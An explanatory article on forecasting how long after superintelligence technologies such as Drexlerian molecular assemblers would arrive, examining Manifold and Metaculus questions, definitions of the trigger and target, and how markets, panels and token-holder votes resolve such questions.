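# Forecasting how long after superintelligence a technology would arrive

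## What a question about a delay after superintelligence asks

Forecasters sometimes estimate how long after superintelligence a technology will arrive. Superintelligence means AI that equals or exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The technology might be a treatment that halts ageing, a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, or a machine that builds objects atom by atom. Neither superintelligence nor any of these technologies exists yet, so the forecast concerns the gap between two unknown dates.

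One such question is *After a superintelligent AI is created, how long will it take* on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. Traders choose among nine answers for how long it will take to build "the first Drexlerian assembler", a hypothetical machine that builds products with atomic precision. The delay is the time between the trigger, which here is the creation of superintelligence, and the target, which is the creation of the first assembler.

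### The assembler question

The machine is named after the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed in 1981 that devices could position molecules mechanically so that reactions happen exactly where a designer wants them. In 1986 he gave the name "assembler" to devices able to "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern" (quoted in Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*). His book *Nanosystems* (1992) set out the technical case, and later work by Chris Phoenix and Drexler favoured desktop factories over microscopic machines that copy themselves. The wider field is now called atomically precise manufacturing, or APM.

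The answer to Manifold's question is the number of days between two events, "according to widespread media and historical consensus". The trigger is an AI that can do any cognitive task humans can do, at least as well as the best humans in that domain. For the target, someone has to demonstrate a general assembler and publish a report on its structure and components. At least two separate research groups, institutions or companies with relevant expertise must then validate the result independently.

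The ninth answer, "Other", covers two very different outcomes. It wins if a molecular assembler turns out to be physically impossible, and also if somebody builds one before superintelligence exists. The text has no rule for the case where superintelligence never arrives.

A copy of the page from 1 February 2026 shows prices of 51% for a delay of 181–365 days, 9% for 366–730 days and 30% for 731 days or more. The five shorter answers, from "less than one day" to "91–180 days", total 8.5%, and "Other" is at 1.5%. These prices imply a 59.5% chance of an assembler within a year of superintelligence and a 68.5% chance within two years. Spreading each price evenly over the days it covers gives a median delay of about eleven months.

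*Drexler's Nanotech Software* (2024), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, links to the market for the suggestion that an assembler will come "about a year after superintelligence". It leaves out the estimate's 30% chance of a wait of more than two years.

The prices also reflect very little trading. The page's header appears to show ten traders and a total of 431 mana, Manifold's play money, in trades, which is less than half of the 1,000 mana that every new user gets free. A copy that Manifold served in April 2025 has the same prices and the same total, which suggests that nobody traded in the ten months between. If each price is spread evenly over the days it covers, an assembler is about sixteen times as likely to arrive on day 181 as on day 180, and about eleven times as likely on day 365 as on day 366. These sudden changes are hard to explain by any view about nanotechnology, but a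 few bets on one answer would easily produce them.

The 1.5% on "Other" looks low for a different reason: on a strict reading of Manifold's text, the right answer might be "Other" even if Drexler's designs worked as intended. The text describes assembly of "arbitrary physically permitted structures". *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, records Drexler's statement that APM does not include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object. The review also lists the physicist Richard Jones, the Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley and the Royal Society among Drexler's critics.

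### Markets, platforms and resolution

Manifold is a prediction market. *Prediction Market FAQ* compares such markets to stock markets, with beliefs about future events in place of companies. On Manifold, a share in an answer pays one mana if the answer is right and nothing if it is wrong, so a share priced at 51% costs 0.51 mana. Someone who thinks the true chance is 60% expects to profit by buying, and the purchase pushes the price up. Trades like this move the price towards what traders collectively believe, and readers treat it as a probability. The price is least reliable as a probability when little money is at stake, because a single bet can then move it a long way.

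Metaculus, which hosts many of the other questions on this subject, is a forecasting platform. Its users enter their probabilities directly, and the site scores them once the answer is known. They buy no shares and stake no money, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains. The headline figure is the community median, which is the middle value of all users' forecasts, with recent forecasts given more weight.

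On either kind of site, somebody has to declare the answer. This step is called resolution, and the text that governs it is the resolution rule. Metaculus lets only administrators resolve questions and likens its resolution criteria to a legal contract. On Manifold, according to its *FAQ*, the person who created a question normally resolves it and can use judgment, though moderators can overturn the decision in exceptional cases. For the assembler question, one user would therefore have to decide what the media and historians agree on, perhaps decades after writing the question. The market appears to close in 2070.

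### Four ways to ask

Many questions measure the delay from AGI (artificial general intelligence) instead of superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, which is a lower threshold, and each question sets its own test for it. Forecasters have asked about the delay in four forms, whether they measure it from AGI or superintelligence.

The assembler question is a duration question, since its answer is the delay itself. Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) is also a duration question, about the delay between weak AGI and superintelligence. Forecasters give a probability distribution over delays from about a day to fifty years. A duration forecast carries more information about the delay than any other form, but it is awkward to settle because someone has to date both events.

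A fixed-window question is about whether the target will exist a set time after the trigger. Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 questions on what the world might look like at that point. In one, the user will_aldred (2024) asks whether a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors, will be under construction; forecasters put the chance at 0.3%. The questions are conditional on AGI arriving and, unless a question states otherwise, not causing human extinction. A low probability in the series therefore doesn't indicate whether forecasters think humanity would survive AGI.

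Experts have also answered fixed-window questions. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an older survey in which experts supposed that machines had reached roughly human level, then estimated the chance of superintelligence within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. These answers give two points on the distribution of delays, whereas a duration question would have elicited the full distribution. They put the median delay between two and thirty years but don't locate it more precisely.

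Other questions are only about the order of events. In the Metaculus question *Will artificial superintelligence precede the achievement of longevity escape velocity*, Natalia_Mendonca asks which of the two milestones comes first, if either comes by 2300. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which life expectancy rises by at least a year every year. The community forecast is 89% for superintelligence coming first, but this doesn't measure the length of the delay, since a medical breakthrough a week later counts the same as one a century later. The assembler question also contains a question about order, within "Other".

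The last form is a calendar date with no trigger. In June 2026, Accrue's *Eccentricity*, a listing of one Manifold user's markets, showed a 32% chance, with 14 traders, that somebody will build a general assembler of Drexler's kind before 2035. Manifold's *Will a complex nanoscale self-replicating assembler be developed before 2040?* stood at 53% in February 2026, and its *Will complex atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?* stood at 41% in May. Metaculus' *Will molecular nanotechnology have been proven feasible by the following years?* covers 2030, 2040 and 2050 separately.

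Calendar questions are the easiest to settle, since nobody has to say when superintelligence began. But their answers depend on both when superintelligence arrives and how long the technology takes after that, while a delay forecast covers only the second. Two traders could both accept the 32% for 2035 and still expect very different delays. One might expect superintelligence in 2028 and years of slow laboratory work afterwards, while the other doubts that superintelligence will arrive before 2034 but thinks an assembler would follow within months. Turning a calendar forecast into a delay forecast, or the reverse, requires a separate forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

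### Why people want the number

The question attracts interest partly because some forecasts are bold. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. She expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop things like molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft "a year or two into this process". If she is right, governments would have very little time between the first clear sign of superintelligence and technologies that could upset the balance of power.

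The delay also affects what people should work on now. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers an argument against early preparation. The argument is that many of the challenges AI may bring will arise only after superintelligence, and that an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that reliably pursues what people intend, can help to solve them. People should therefore concentrate on alignment today and leave the rest for later. How far that advice holds depends partly on the delay for each technology. If a new weapon comes ten years after an aligned superintelligence, people have a decade to prepare with its help, but if the weapon comes in the first week, they have to prepare before superintelligence arrives.

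Medicine gives another reason. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the deaths it might prevent, about 170,000 a day from all causes. In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, once rejuvenation medicine keeps their mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or when *x* is below about 97%.

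In that model, mortality falls at the moment of launch, so the delay between superintelligence and the medicine is zero. If people instead went on dying at the old rate for twenty years after launch, the break-even risk for the average person would drop only from 97% to about 95%, because the centuries of life gained by the survivors would far outweigh everything else. The delay matters far more for people near the end of their lives. Someone with a life expectancy of five years and a constant risk of death has about a 2% chance of surviving a twenty-year wait.

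### Where a forecast can go wrong

A trader pricing "181–365 days" first has to settle what counts as superintelligence. "Any cognitive task" is a demanding test. An AI might do nearly all the research that leads to an assembler but still fail at some unrelated task, in which case the delay would not have begun. Other definitions would start the delay at a different point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. The target technology is also hard to define, as Drexler's remark about universal assemblers shows.

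Even with both definitions fixed, the dates may be imprecise. In Metaculus' *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known, how many hours*, forecasters estimate how much earlier than the public announcement historians will date the first AGI. The community estimate was 1,210 hours, or about fifty days. Starting the assembler delay that much earlier could change it from "1–7 days" to "32–90 days".

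The trader then has to combine two uncertain dates, which is easy to do badly, and predict what would happen in a world with a superintelligence, which nobody has seen. The reward for a correct forecast is play money, possibly paid in 2070, so a trader might reasonably decide that the question isn't worth the effort.

The forecast mainly depends on how much superintelligence would speed up research and how much work an assembler requires. Genewein and colleagues warn that superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it would reshape matter with nanobots, cure ageing or build Dyson spheres. Epoch AI finds that people have thought hard about how capable future AIs might be but have rarely worked out how difficult any particular technology is to build. A trader with an excellent estimate of AI capabilities can still only guess at the delay if they are guessing at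 how hard an assembler is to build.

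## How the definitions of the two events change the delay

The delay depends on how the trigger and the target are defined. For the same course of history, a stricter definition of superintelligence makes the trigger later and shortens the delay, while a stricter definition of an assembler makes the target later and lengthens it. Two forecasters who agree on everything that will happen can therefore give different answers if they use different definitions.

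If superintelligence is defined strictly, the technology may arrive first, and the answer to Manifold's assembler question would then be "Other". A stricter definition should therefore shift probability from long delays to both short delays and "Other".

### Three thresholds for superintelligence

On Manifold, an AI that only ties with the best humans counts as superintelligent, provided it does so at every cognitive task.

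The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, defines two levels. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the lower one, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), as better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. That is close to Manifold's trigger, but "virtually all" allows a few exceptions. The group uses "superintelligence" only for the higher level, AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI's lead over the best humans must be twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

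Lifland and colleagues put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Someone who mistook this for a forecast of superintelligence, as the group defines it, would measure the delay from too early a date and overestimate it.

Genewein and colleagues give the strictest of the three definitions. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and would finish the work at least ten times faster. They place a system that only matches human experts somewhere between AGI and superintelligence, so an AI that barely met Manifold's definition would probably not meet theirs.

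This last definition partly determines the delay. If tens of thousands of experts could develop an assembler in ten years, an AI that meets the definition could do it in about one. The forecaster still has to judge whether the experts could do it in ten years. Manifold's definition doesn't limit the delay in this way, because an AI that only equals the best chemist might need as long as that chemist would.

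### One history, three delays

Suppose that AI first equals the best humans at every cognitive task on 1 March 2029. By 1 January 2030 it is much better than they are at virtually all such tasks, and by 1 November 2030 it outperforms large organisations of experts. On 1 June 2031, researchers complete the first general assembler. These dates are invented, but they give three different answers to Manifold's question:

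| Trigger | Date reached | Delay | Manifold answer and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the best humans | 1 March 2029 | 822 days | 731 days or more (30%) |
| Much better than the best humans | 1 January 2030 | 516 days | 366–730 days (9%) |
| Better than large organisations | 1 November 2030 | 212 days | 181–365 days (51%) |

The longest delay is almost four times the shortest, although the assembler arrives on the same day in all three rows. A stricter definition of the assembler would lengthen every delay by the same amount. For example, if the assembler also had to be cheap to run, and that took engineers another two years, each delay would be two years longer.

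If a few people instead remained better than any AI at one minor cognitive skill until July 2031, the assembler would come before superintelligence on a strict reading of "any cognitive task", and the answer in the first row would become "Other". The other two definitions require only "virtually all" tasks, so their delays would stay the same.

### The AGI tests on Metaculus

Questions that count from AGI often use a list of tests instead of a comparison with the best humans. Metaculus has two such lists. The easier one belongs to Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and a single unified system has to pass all of it:

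- a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person, at the level of the silver Loebner Prize for chatbots
- the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, at the 75th percentile and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data
- the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which the system has to learn from the screen and explore through all 24 rooms

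By March 2026 only the Atari game was left, according to a post by the business professor Ethan Mollick, summarised in Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026). Mollick credits GPT-3 with the pronoun puzzles, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test. But the SAT result depends on a lenient reading of the criterion. Developers train large models on much of the public web, which probably contains more than ten SAT exams, so a strict judge could fail every current model even though the models can easily do the mathematics.

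The harder list defines a "general AI" system. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies all four tests from Metaculus. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, with judges asking difficult questions designed to expose it. Given suitable robotic hardware, it must assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It must also average 90% on a large set of questions from many academic fields, and score 90% on interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

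A leading model should now be able to pass the two written tests. Genewein and colleagues mention a case in which AI translated a program of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks, a task far harder than an interview problem. The long Turing test and the model car remain. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes a trial in which people chatted with GPT-4.5 and a person for five minutes, then guessed which was human. The long test is much harder because it lasts two hours and uses expert questioners. Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on a similar adversarial test, was still open in May 2026.

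The harder list has become easier to satisfy. Manifold's copy requires a 90% average on the academic test and at least 75% on every subject, but the Metaculus wording recorded in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* in March 2026 requires only the 90% average. Forecasts made before and after that change refer to slightly different triggers.

In mid-2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI. The choice between these two definitions of AGI therefore moved the start of the delay by more than three years. In October 2025, the difference was almost six years.

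The harder AGI might arrive after superintelligence. In mid-2026 the Metaculus median for the delay from weak AGI to superintelligence was 28 months. Adding that to the weak AGI median of September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Adding medians is a rough method, but the order is plausible because general AI has to be able to build a model car, while a superintelligence could have purely cognitive abilities. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI will automate physical tasks after cognitive ones, since physical work is more varied and its data are expensive to collect.

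### Why there may be no single start date

The models that Mollick lists came out in 2020, 2023 and 2025, so AI passed the tests for a single trigger over at least five years. When a trigger requires several tests, the delay starts when AI passes the last one, and that test may have little to do with the target. For example, skill at an Atari game from 1984 is poor evidence of progress in chemistry.

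Forecasting is a more recent case. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialists said AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters (people with the best records in earlier tournaments) at conditional questions, which are about what would happen if some other event occurred. Under Manifold's wording, that weakness alone would delay the trigger.

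Genewein and colleagues expect this unevenness to continue. Their theoretical measure of intelligence rises smoothly with computing power, but they note that a real system may be far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Self-improvement doesn't provide a clear starting point either. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi argues that it doesn't begin at a single moment, though we can still usefully speak of a point by which it has clearly begun.

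The delay also depends on whether we start counting when AI becomes able to do the work or when people actually use it for that work. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge jobs less than ten years after it becomes able to do 90% of them. Counting from the second event could therefore mean starting a decade later.

Estimates that sound alike may also start from different events. Cotra's "year or two" to molecular nanotechnology, which Epoch AI quotes, starts once a vast population of superhuman agents is working on new technologies. Manifold's median of about eleven months starts with the first superintelligent AI, which might exist for some time before anyone can run it in such numbers. Measured from the same event, the two forecasts would be further apart.

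### Three versions of the target

The researcher Ben Snodin divides atomically precise manufacturing (APM) into three levels. One of them, core APM, is a system of atomically precise nanoscale machines that mechanically assemble small molecules into useful products with exactly the intended structure. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in cells, are a natural example because they join amino acids in this way.

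Complex APM is much closer to a factory. Very stiff machines work in a vacuum at high speed and pass their products to progressively larger assembly systems, which can make objects a metre long or more. Consequential APM is complex APM that can make a range of high-performance products for at most $1,000 a kilogram, with each kilogram of machinery making a kilogram of product in three days or less.

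Manifold has a market for each level, with numerical criteria, on whether it will exist before 2040. For complex APM, a 100 kg system must make 1 kg a day. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so the system would have to place roughly 6 × 10²⁰ atoms every second. Consequential APM must produce about 33 times as much for its weight. A laboratory could therefore demonstrate core APM years before anyone achieves consequential APM, and the delay after superintelligence would depend heavily on which level the forecaster meant.

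The general assembler in Manifold's delay question doesn't fit neatly on this scale. The question sets no limit on cost and no minimum output, so a machine that took a year to make a speck of material could count. But the machine has to be able to build "arbitrary physically permitted structures", which is more than any of Snodin's levels requires.

### What the prices before 2040 can show

Manifold's *Will atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?* covers core APM, and Manifold's *Will consequential atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?* covers the most demanding level. The available prices for the three markets come from different dates:

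| Level | Price | Date of copy | Traders | Mana traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 59% | March 2025 | 3 | 27 |
| Complex | 41% | May 2026 | 13 | 259 |
| Consequential | 45% | April 2025 | 19 | 957 |

Every consequential system is also a complex system, so consequential APM can't be more likely than complex APM. If the prices had been 41% for complex APM and 45% for consequential APM on the same day, a trader could have guaranteed a profit. A "yes" share in complex APM would cost 0.41 mana and a "no" share in consequential APM 0.55, or 0.96 in total. At least one of the two shares always pays 1 mana, and both pay if engineers reach the complex level but not the consequential one.

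However, the copies are thirteen months apart, so they don't prove that traders contradicted themselves. The price for complex APM may have been above 45% in April 2025 and fallen later. The prices also can't show how long engineers would need to get from one level to the next. Estimating that would require prices from the same day for several deadlines, and far more trading.

Manifold's tests don't guarantee that core APM is the easiest level, although it looks easiest and has the highest price. A core system may make at most one error per million atoms, while a complex system only has to get 99.9% of the structure right. That allows a thousand times as many errors, so a factory could pass the complex test and fail the core one. The core market's examples are also looser than its rule. One allows a defect in every 10,000 unit cells of a crystal, which in silicon, with eight atoms per unit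 cell, is one defect per 80,000 atoms.

The core market also quotes Snodin's estimate of a 1–2% chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 without transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. This estimate isn't comparable with the market's 59%, which includes futures with transformative AI. Snodin's "advanced nanotechnology" also has to be roughly as productive as consequential APM, so the 45% market is the closer match.

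In 2022, Snodin estimated the chance for those futures separately by multiplying three guesses: a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50% chance that the technology is physically possible, and a 40% chance that it would then follow before 2040. The product is about 3%, which brings the total to 4–5%. The first guess now looks far too low. Raising it to 90% lifts the product to 18%, and the 40% should rise too, because an earlier start leaves more years before 2040. But even if the technology were certain to follow in time, the product would only reach 45%. Anyone who accepts Manifold's price is therefore probably more confident than Snodin that the technology is physically possible.

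## Who decides that the events have happened: media reports, consensus and panels

Even when everyone agrees on what superintelligence and an assembler are, somebody has to decide when each arrived. People may take months or years to recognise that an invention works, so the dates they record can differ from the true ones. To be right, forecasters have to predict the delay between the recorded dates, which requires predicting how the people who record them will decide.

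### How late recognition changes the delay

The recorded delay depends on the true delay and two lags:

*recorded delay = true delay + lag in recognising the target − lag in recognising the trigger*

Recognizing the assembler late makes the recorded delay longer, and recognizing superintelligence late makes it shorter. If the two lags are equal, they cancel out. A lag can also be negative, for example if people announce superintelligence before it exists.

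Suppose that a laboratory creates a superintelligence in month 0 and engineers build an assembler in month 12. Other research groups validate the assembler in month 18, which is also when the media and most experts accept that the AI is superintelligent. The recorded delay is then 0 months, although the actual delay was 12 months.

A recorded delay of zero could be quite common, because an assembler might be what finally convinces people that the AI is superintelligent. The lag for the trigger would then equal the true delay plus the lag for the target, so the recorded delay would be zero no matter how long the engineers had taken.

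Historians might later date the trigger differently. If the laboratory's records show that the AI was already superintelligent in month 0, historians can use that date, and the lag for the trigger disappears. They can also date the assembler to its first demonstration instead of its validation. The same history then has four possible answers on Manifold:

| Date used for superintelligence | Date used for the assembler | Recorded delay | Manifold answer |
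|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition (month 18) | Validation (month 18) | 0 months | Less than one day |
| Creation (month 0) | Validation (month 18) | 18 months | 366–730 days |
| Creation (month 0) | Demonstration (month 12) | 12 months | 181–365 days |
| Recognition (month 18) | Demonstration (month 12) | −6 months | Other |

In the last row, the assembler appears to have come before superintelligence. Manifold's rule of "widespread media and historical consensus" doesn't settle whether it did, because journalists tend to report the date when they notice something, while historians look for the date when it happened. Forecasters on Metaculus expected historians to date the first AGI only about fifty days before its public announcement, far less than the 18 months in this example.

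Unreleased models could make the lag much longer. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model, so they can't recognise it as superintelligent, but the company can already use it for research. The true delay would then start before anyone outside the company knew.

Some questions exclude hidden models by definition. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI has to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. This makes the trigger easier to date, but the delay is then measured from a product launch. If a company kept a superintelligence in-house for two years and used it to develop an assembler in that time, such a question could record a delay of zero or less.

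### Named tests and named judges

A named test leaves the least room for judgment. Forecasters have to predict when a system will pass and when somebody will publish the result. They also have to predict whether anyone will run the test, which is a concern if it needs expert judges for two hours or a robot that can build a model car.

A question can instead name a judge. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) used both approaches in a 2022 tournament with 169 forecasters. It asked when a single AI system would pass a four-part test much like Metaculus' harder list, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

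According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results with FRI, the superforecasters' median date for the test was 2060. They gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050 and a 74.8% chance by 2100. Linear interpolation between those points gives a median date of about 2077 for Bostrom's affirmation, 17 years after their median for the test. For all experts, the same method gives about 2056, ten years after their median for the test.

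Part of this difference may come from Bostrom's standards, which forecasters had to guess. Unless someone could take his place, they also had to guess how long he would be able to answer, since he was born in 1973 and would turn 127 in 2100.

A follow-up survey used a substantive definition of AGI rather than a judge's opinion. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world to a similar degree. The 78 superforecasters who answered gave this a 13% chance by 2070, while about thirty of them had given a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. The comparison is rough because the groups differ in size and FRI did not reward accuracy in the follow-up. But it suggests that many of them expected Bostrom to affirm AGI well before AI could replace all human labour.

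### Credible reports and consensus

Other questions depend on published reports. Kalshi, a prediction market regulated in the US, has an in-house team that checks outcomes against sources it names in advance, such as government statistics. Its traders are therefore predicting what a particular source will publish. A review committee handles ambiguous cases, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026).

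The choice of source can change the answer even to a simple question about the weather. In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) compare questions from two prediction markets about the highest temperature in New York City. Kalshi uses a weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket uses one at LaGuardia Airport. The two places often record different temperatures, so both markets can correctly pay out on different answers.

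No independent source routinely measures whether superintelligence has arrived, as weather stations do for temperature. The company that builds it may be the only organisation able to measure what it can do, and that company could have commercial reasons to exaggerate or legal reasons to keep quiet. If a question's rules accept "credible reports", forecasters would have to predict which reports the platform will believe.

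"Widespread consensus" is even vaguer. Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* counts an AI as AGI if the general consensus among experts is that it meets "their criteria for AGI". Experts have different criteria, and the question includes no rule for choosing the experts or counting their opinions. Traders have to predict when experts will agree and how the question's creator will interpret the result.

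The market also requires both superintelligence and major disruption caused by a superintelligence, such as large advances in nanotechnology or mass layoffs, within six months of the first AGI. If experts take two years to agree on which system was the first AGI, they will have to work out in retrospect whether the other events met that deadline. The result could change if they later chose an earlier system.

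### A monthly poll of users

One Manifold user tried to avoid relying on a single person's judgment by creating a market that depends on a vote. The site's users vote in monthly polls on whether weak AGI exists and whether weak superintelligence exists, and traders bet on whether the two polls will reach "yes" majorities six months or less apart. "Weak" means that the system doesn't need to manipulate physical objects, and the polls don't define AGI or superintelligence any further.

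The delay begins in the first month when more users answer yes than no to the AGI poll. The market resolves "no" if seven or more months pass before the same happens in the superintelligence poll, and "yes" otherwise, even if users recognise superintelligence before AGI. The creator calls that outcome a contradiction but still counts it as a short delay. The assembler market would instead resolve to "Other" if the target came before its trigger.

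Traders are predicting how quickly users will change their minds. Suppose the share who believe superintelligence has arrived is always 12 percentage points below the share who believe AGI has. If both shares rise by three points a month, they reach a majority four months apart and the answer is "yes", but if they rise by one point a month, the gap is a year and the answer is "no". A news story or a change in who votes could alter those rates without any change in the technology.

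Polls can also date a trigger early. When the user created the market in 2024, a third of respondents already thought that weak AGI existed, and the trend pointed to a majority in February 2025. That would have been 31 months before September 2027, the median date that Metaculus forecasters later gave for passing the weak AGI tests. The lag relative to those tests would have been negative, making the recorded delay longer.

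The poll is easier to check than "widespread consensus", since anyone can count the votes and see the month when a majority appears. But it only measures what Manifold users believe, and they may know little about a laboratory's unreleased models or about AI research in general. An expert panel is meant to solve this problem.

### What LEAP's 23% measured

FRI surveys AI experts about once a month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. The initial results come from 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report the experts' answers to a question about the state of AI at the end of 2030.

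The question describes three scenarios. With slow progress, AI can write good literature reviews and do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. With moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs that would take that person up to five days. With rapid progress, which is close to superintelligence, AI can compete with and surpass the best human minds, and autonomous AI researchers can reduce years of research to days, weeks or months.

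Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match in December 2030, when FRI plans to hold the vote. This is a metaprediction, a forecast of what a panel will later say, not the probability of the scenario itself. But when FRI released the report in November 2025, it presented the average answers, 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, as the chances that the world would be closest to those scenarios.

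Critics objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. A candidate who is predicted to get 55% of the vote may have a far higher than 55% chance of winning. And a panelist who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would give the same answer as one whose best guess was 23%.

The relationship between the two numbers depends on how well the panel recognises rapid progress. Let *p* be a panelist's probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and *b* the share that would choose it otherwise. The expected share is:

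*s = p × a + (1 − p) × b*

Murphy and colleagues score this type of answer by its squared error, so a panelist does best by giving the expected share. If *p* is 23%, *a* is 85% and *b* is 20%, the best answer is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. If FRI scored answers by their absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. A panelist whose belief about AI is 23% would therefore do best to answer either 35% or 20%, depending on the scoring rule.

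Working backwards from the published figure is just as uncertain. Rearranging the formula gives *p* = (*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*). With *s* at 23%, the panelist's probability of rapid progress would be:

- about 5% if 85% of the panel would recognise rapid progress and 20% would see it where it hadn't happened
- about 16% if those shares were 90% and 10%
- about 28% if they were 70% and 5%
- 23% if the panel would be unanimous and right in every case

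We also can't be sure that panelists answered the question as written. The scenarios and rules take up more than three pages, and a panelist could easily read them and then just give the chance of each scenario. One superforecaster who took part admitted making this mistake. Murphy and colleagues dropped another question, about AI in schools, because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways.

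The choice of scenarios caused a separate dispute. Panelists in 2030 must choose one of the three, so someone who thinks AI has barely improved would still have to vote for slow progress. Critics thought even the slow scenario was very ambitious, while one of the report's authors replied that some people believed AI had already reached it. The author agreed that the report should have described the results as forecasts of the "best matching" scenario.

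The authors defended the metaprediction as a form of intersubjective resolution, in which a group's judgment stands in for a fact that nobody can check. People might still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but FRI can count the votes and reward accurate forecasts. The authors also trusted the panel as a whole more than any one member. A panelist who would call progress rapid whatever happened could still make a useful prediction about everyone else.

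This is a good reason to ask about the vote, but the answer can't be read as the probability of rapid progress. A panelist who answers 50% might think that rapid progress has an even chance and that the panel will recognise it if it happens, or might expect the panel to vote at random. The critics suggested also asking for the panelist's own probability, even though nobody could score it.

By 2 December 2025, FRI had changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. FRI maintained that the error had little effect on its main findings, which is fair, since this was one of 18 questions. But it was the question closest to superintelligence, and readers had reason to take the 23% as an expert forecast of it.

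The term "intersubjective" can also confuse readers of the report. Murphy and colleagues classify the 2030 vote as "ground truth", in effect treating its outcome as the fact that forecasters have to predict. They state that no question in the first three surveys uses intersubjective resolution, but they plan to encourage honest voting in 2030 with an intersubjective method, which compares people's answers with each other.

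In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP expert panel for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year if this happens. The median expert answered 80% and 2050. The 80% is a probability about the panel's opinion rather than about AGI itself. Measuring a delay this way would require a similar question about the later technology, and a panel that lasts long enough to judge both events.

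### Votes by token holders

Polymarket, where people trade with cryptocurrency, settles disputed answers by a vote among people with a financial stake. It uses UMA, a blockchain system with its own tradable token. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. According to Kota, others then have between two hours and two days to challenge the answer. If nobody does, it stands.

On Polymarket, an initial challenge can lead to a new request for an answer. If the dispute continues, UMA's token holders vote, and people with more tokens have more votes. They submit their votes in secret and then reveal them. The vote takes two to four days, and voters on the losing side lose some of their tokens.

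This penalty should encourage voters to be accurate, but it also gives them a reason to vote as they expect others to vote. Both incentives usually lead to the same answer when the facts are clear. If the wording is ambiguous, however, traders are predicting how the largest token holders will interpret it, while those holders are trying to predict each other's votes.

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, describe a case in which people agreed on the facts but disagreed about what counts as a suit. A Polymarket question with more than $200 million in trades was whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders considered this a suit, while others objected that he wore no tie or that the pieces didn't match. UMA token holders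 voted for "no", and angry traders complained that a few large holders controlled the vote. UMA's co-founder denied manipulation.

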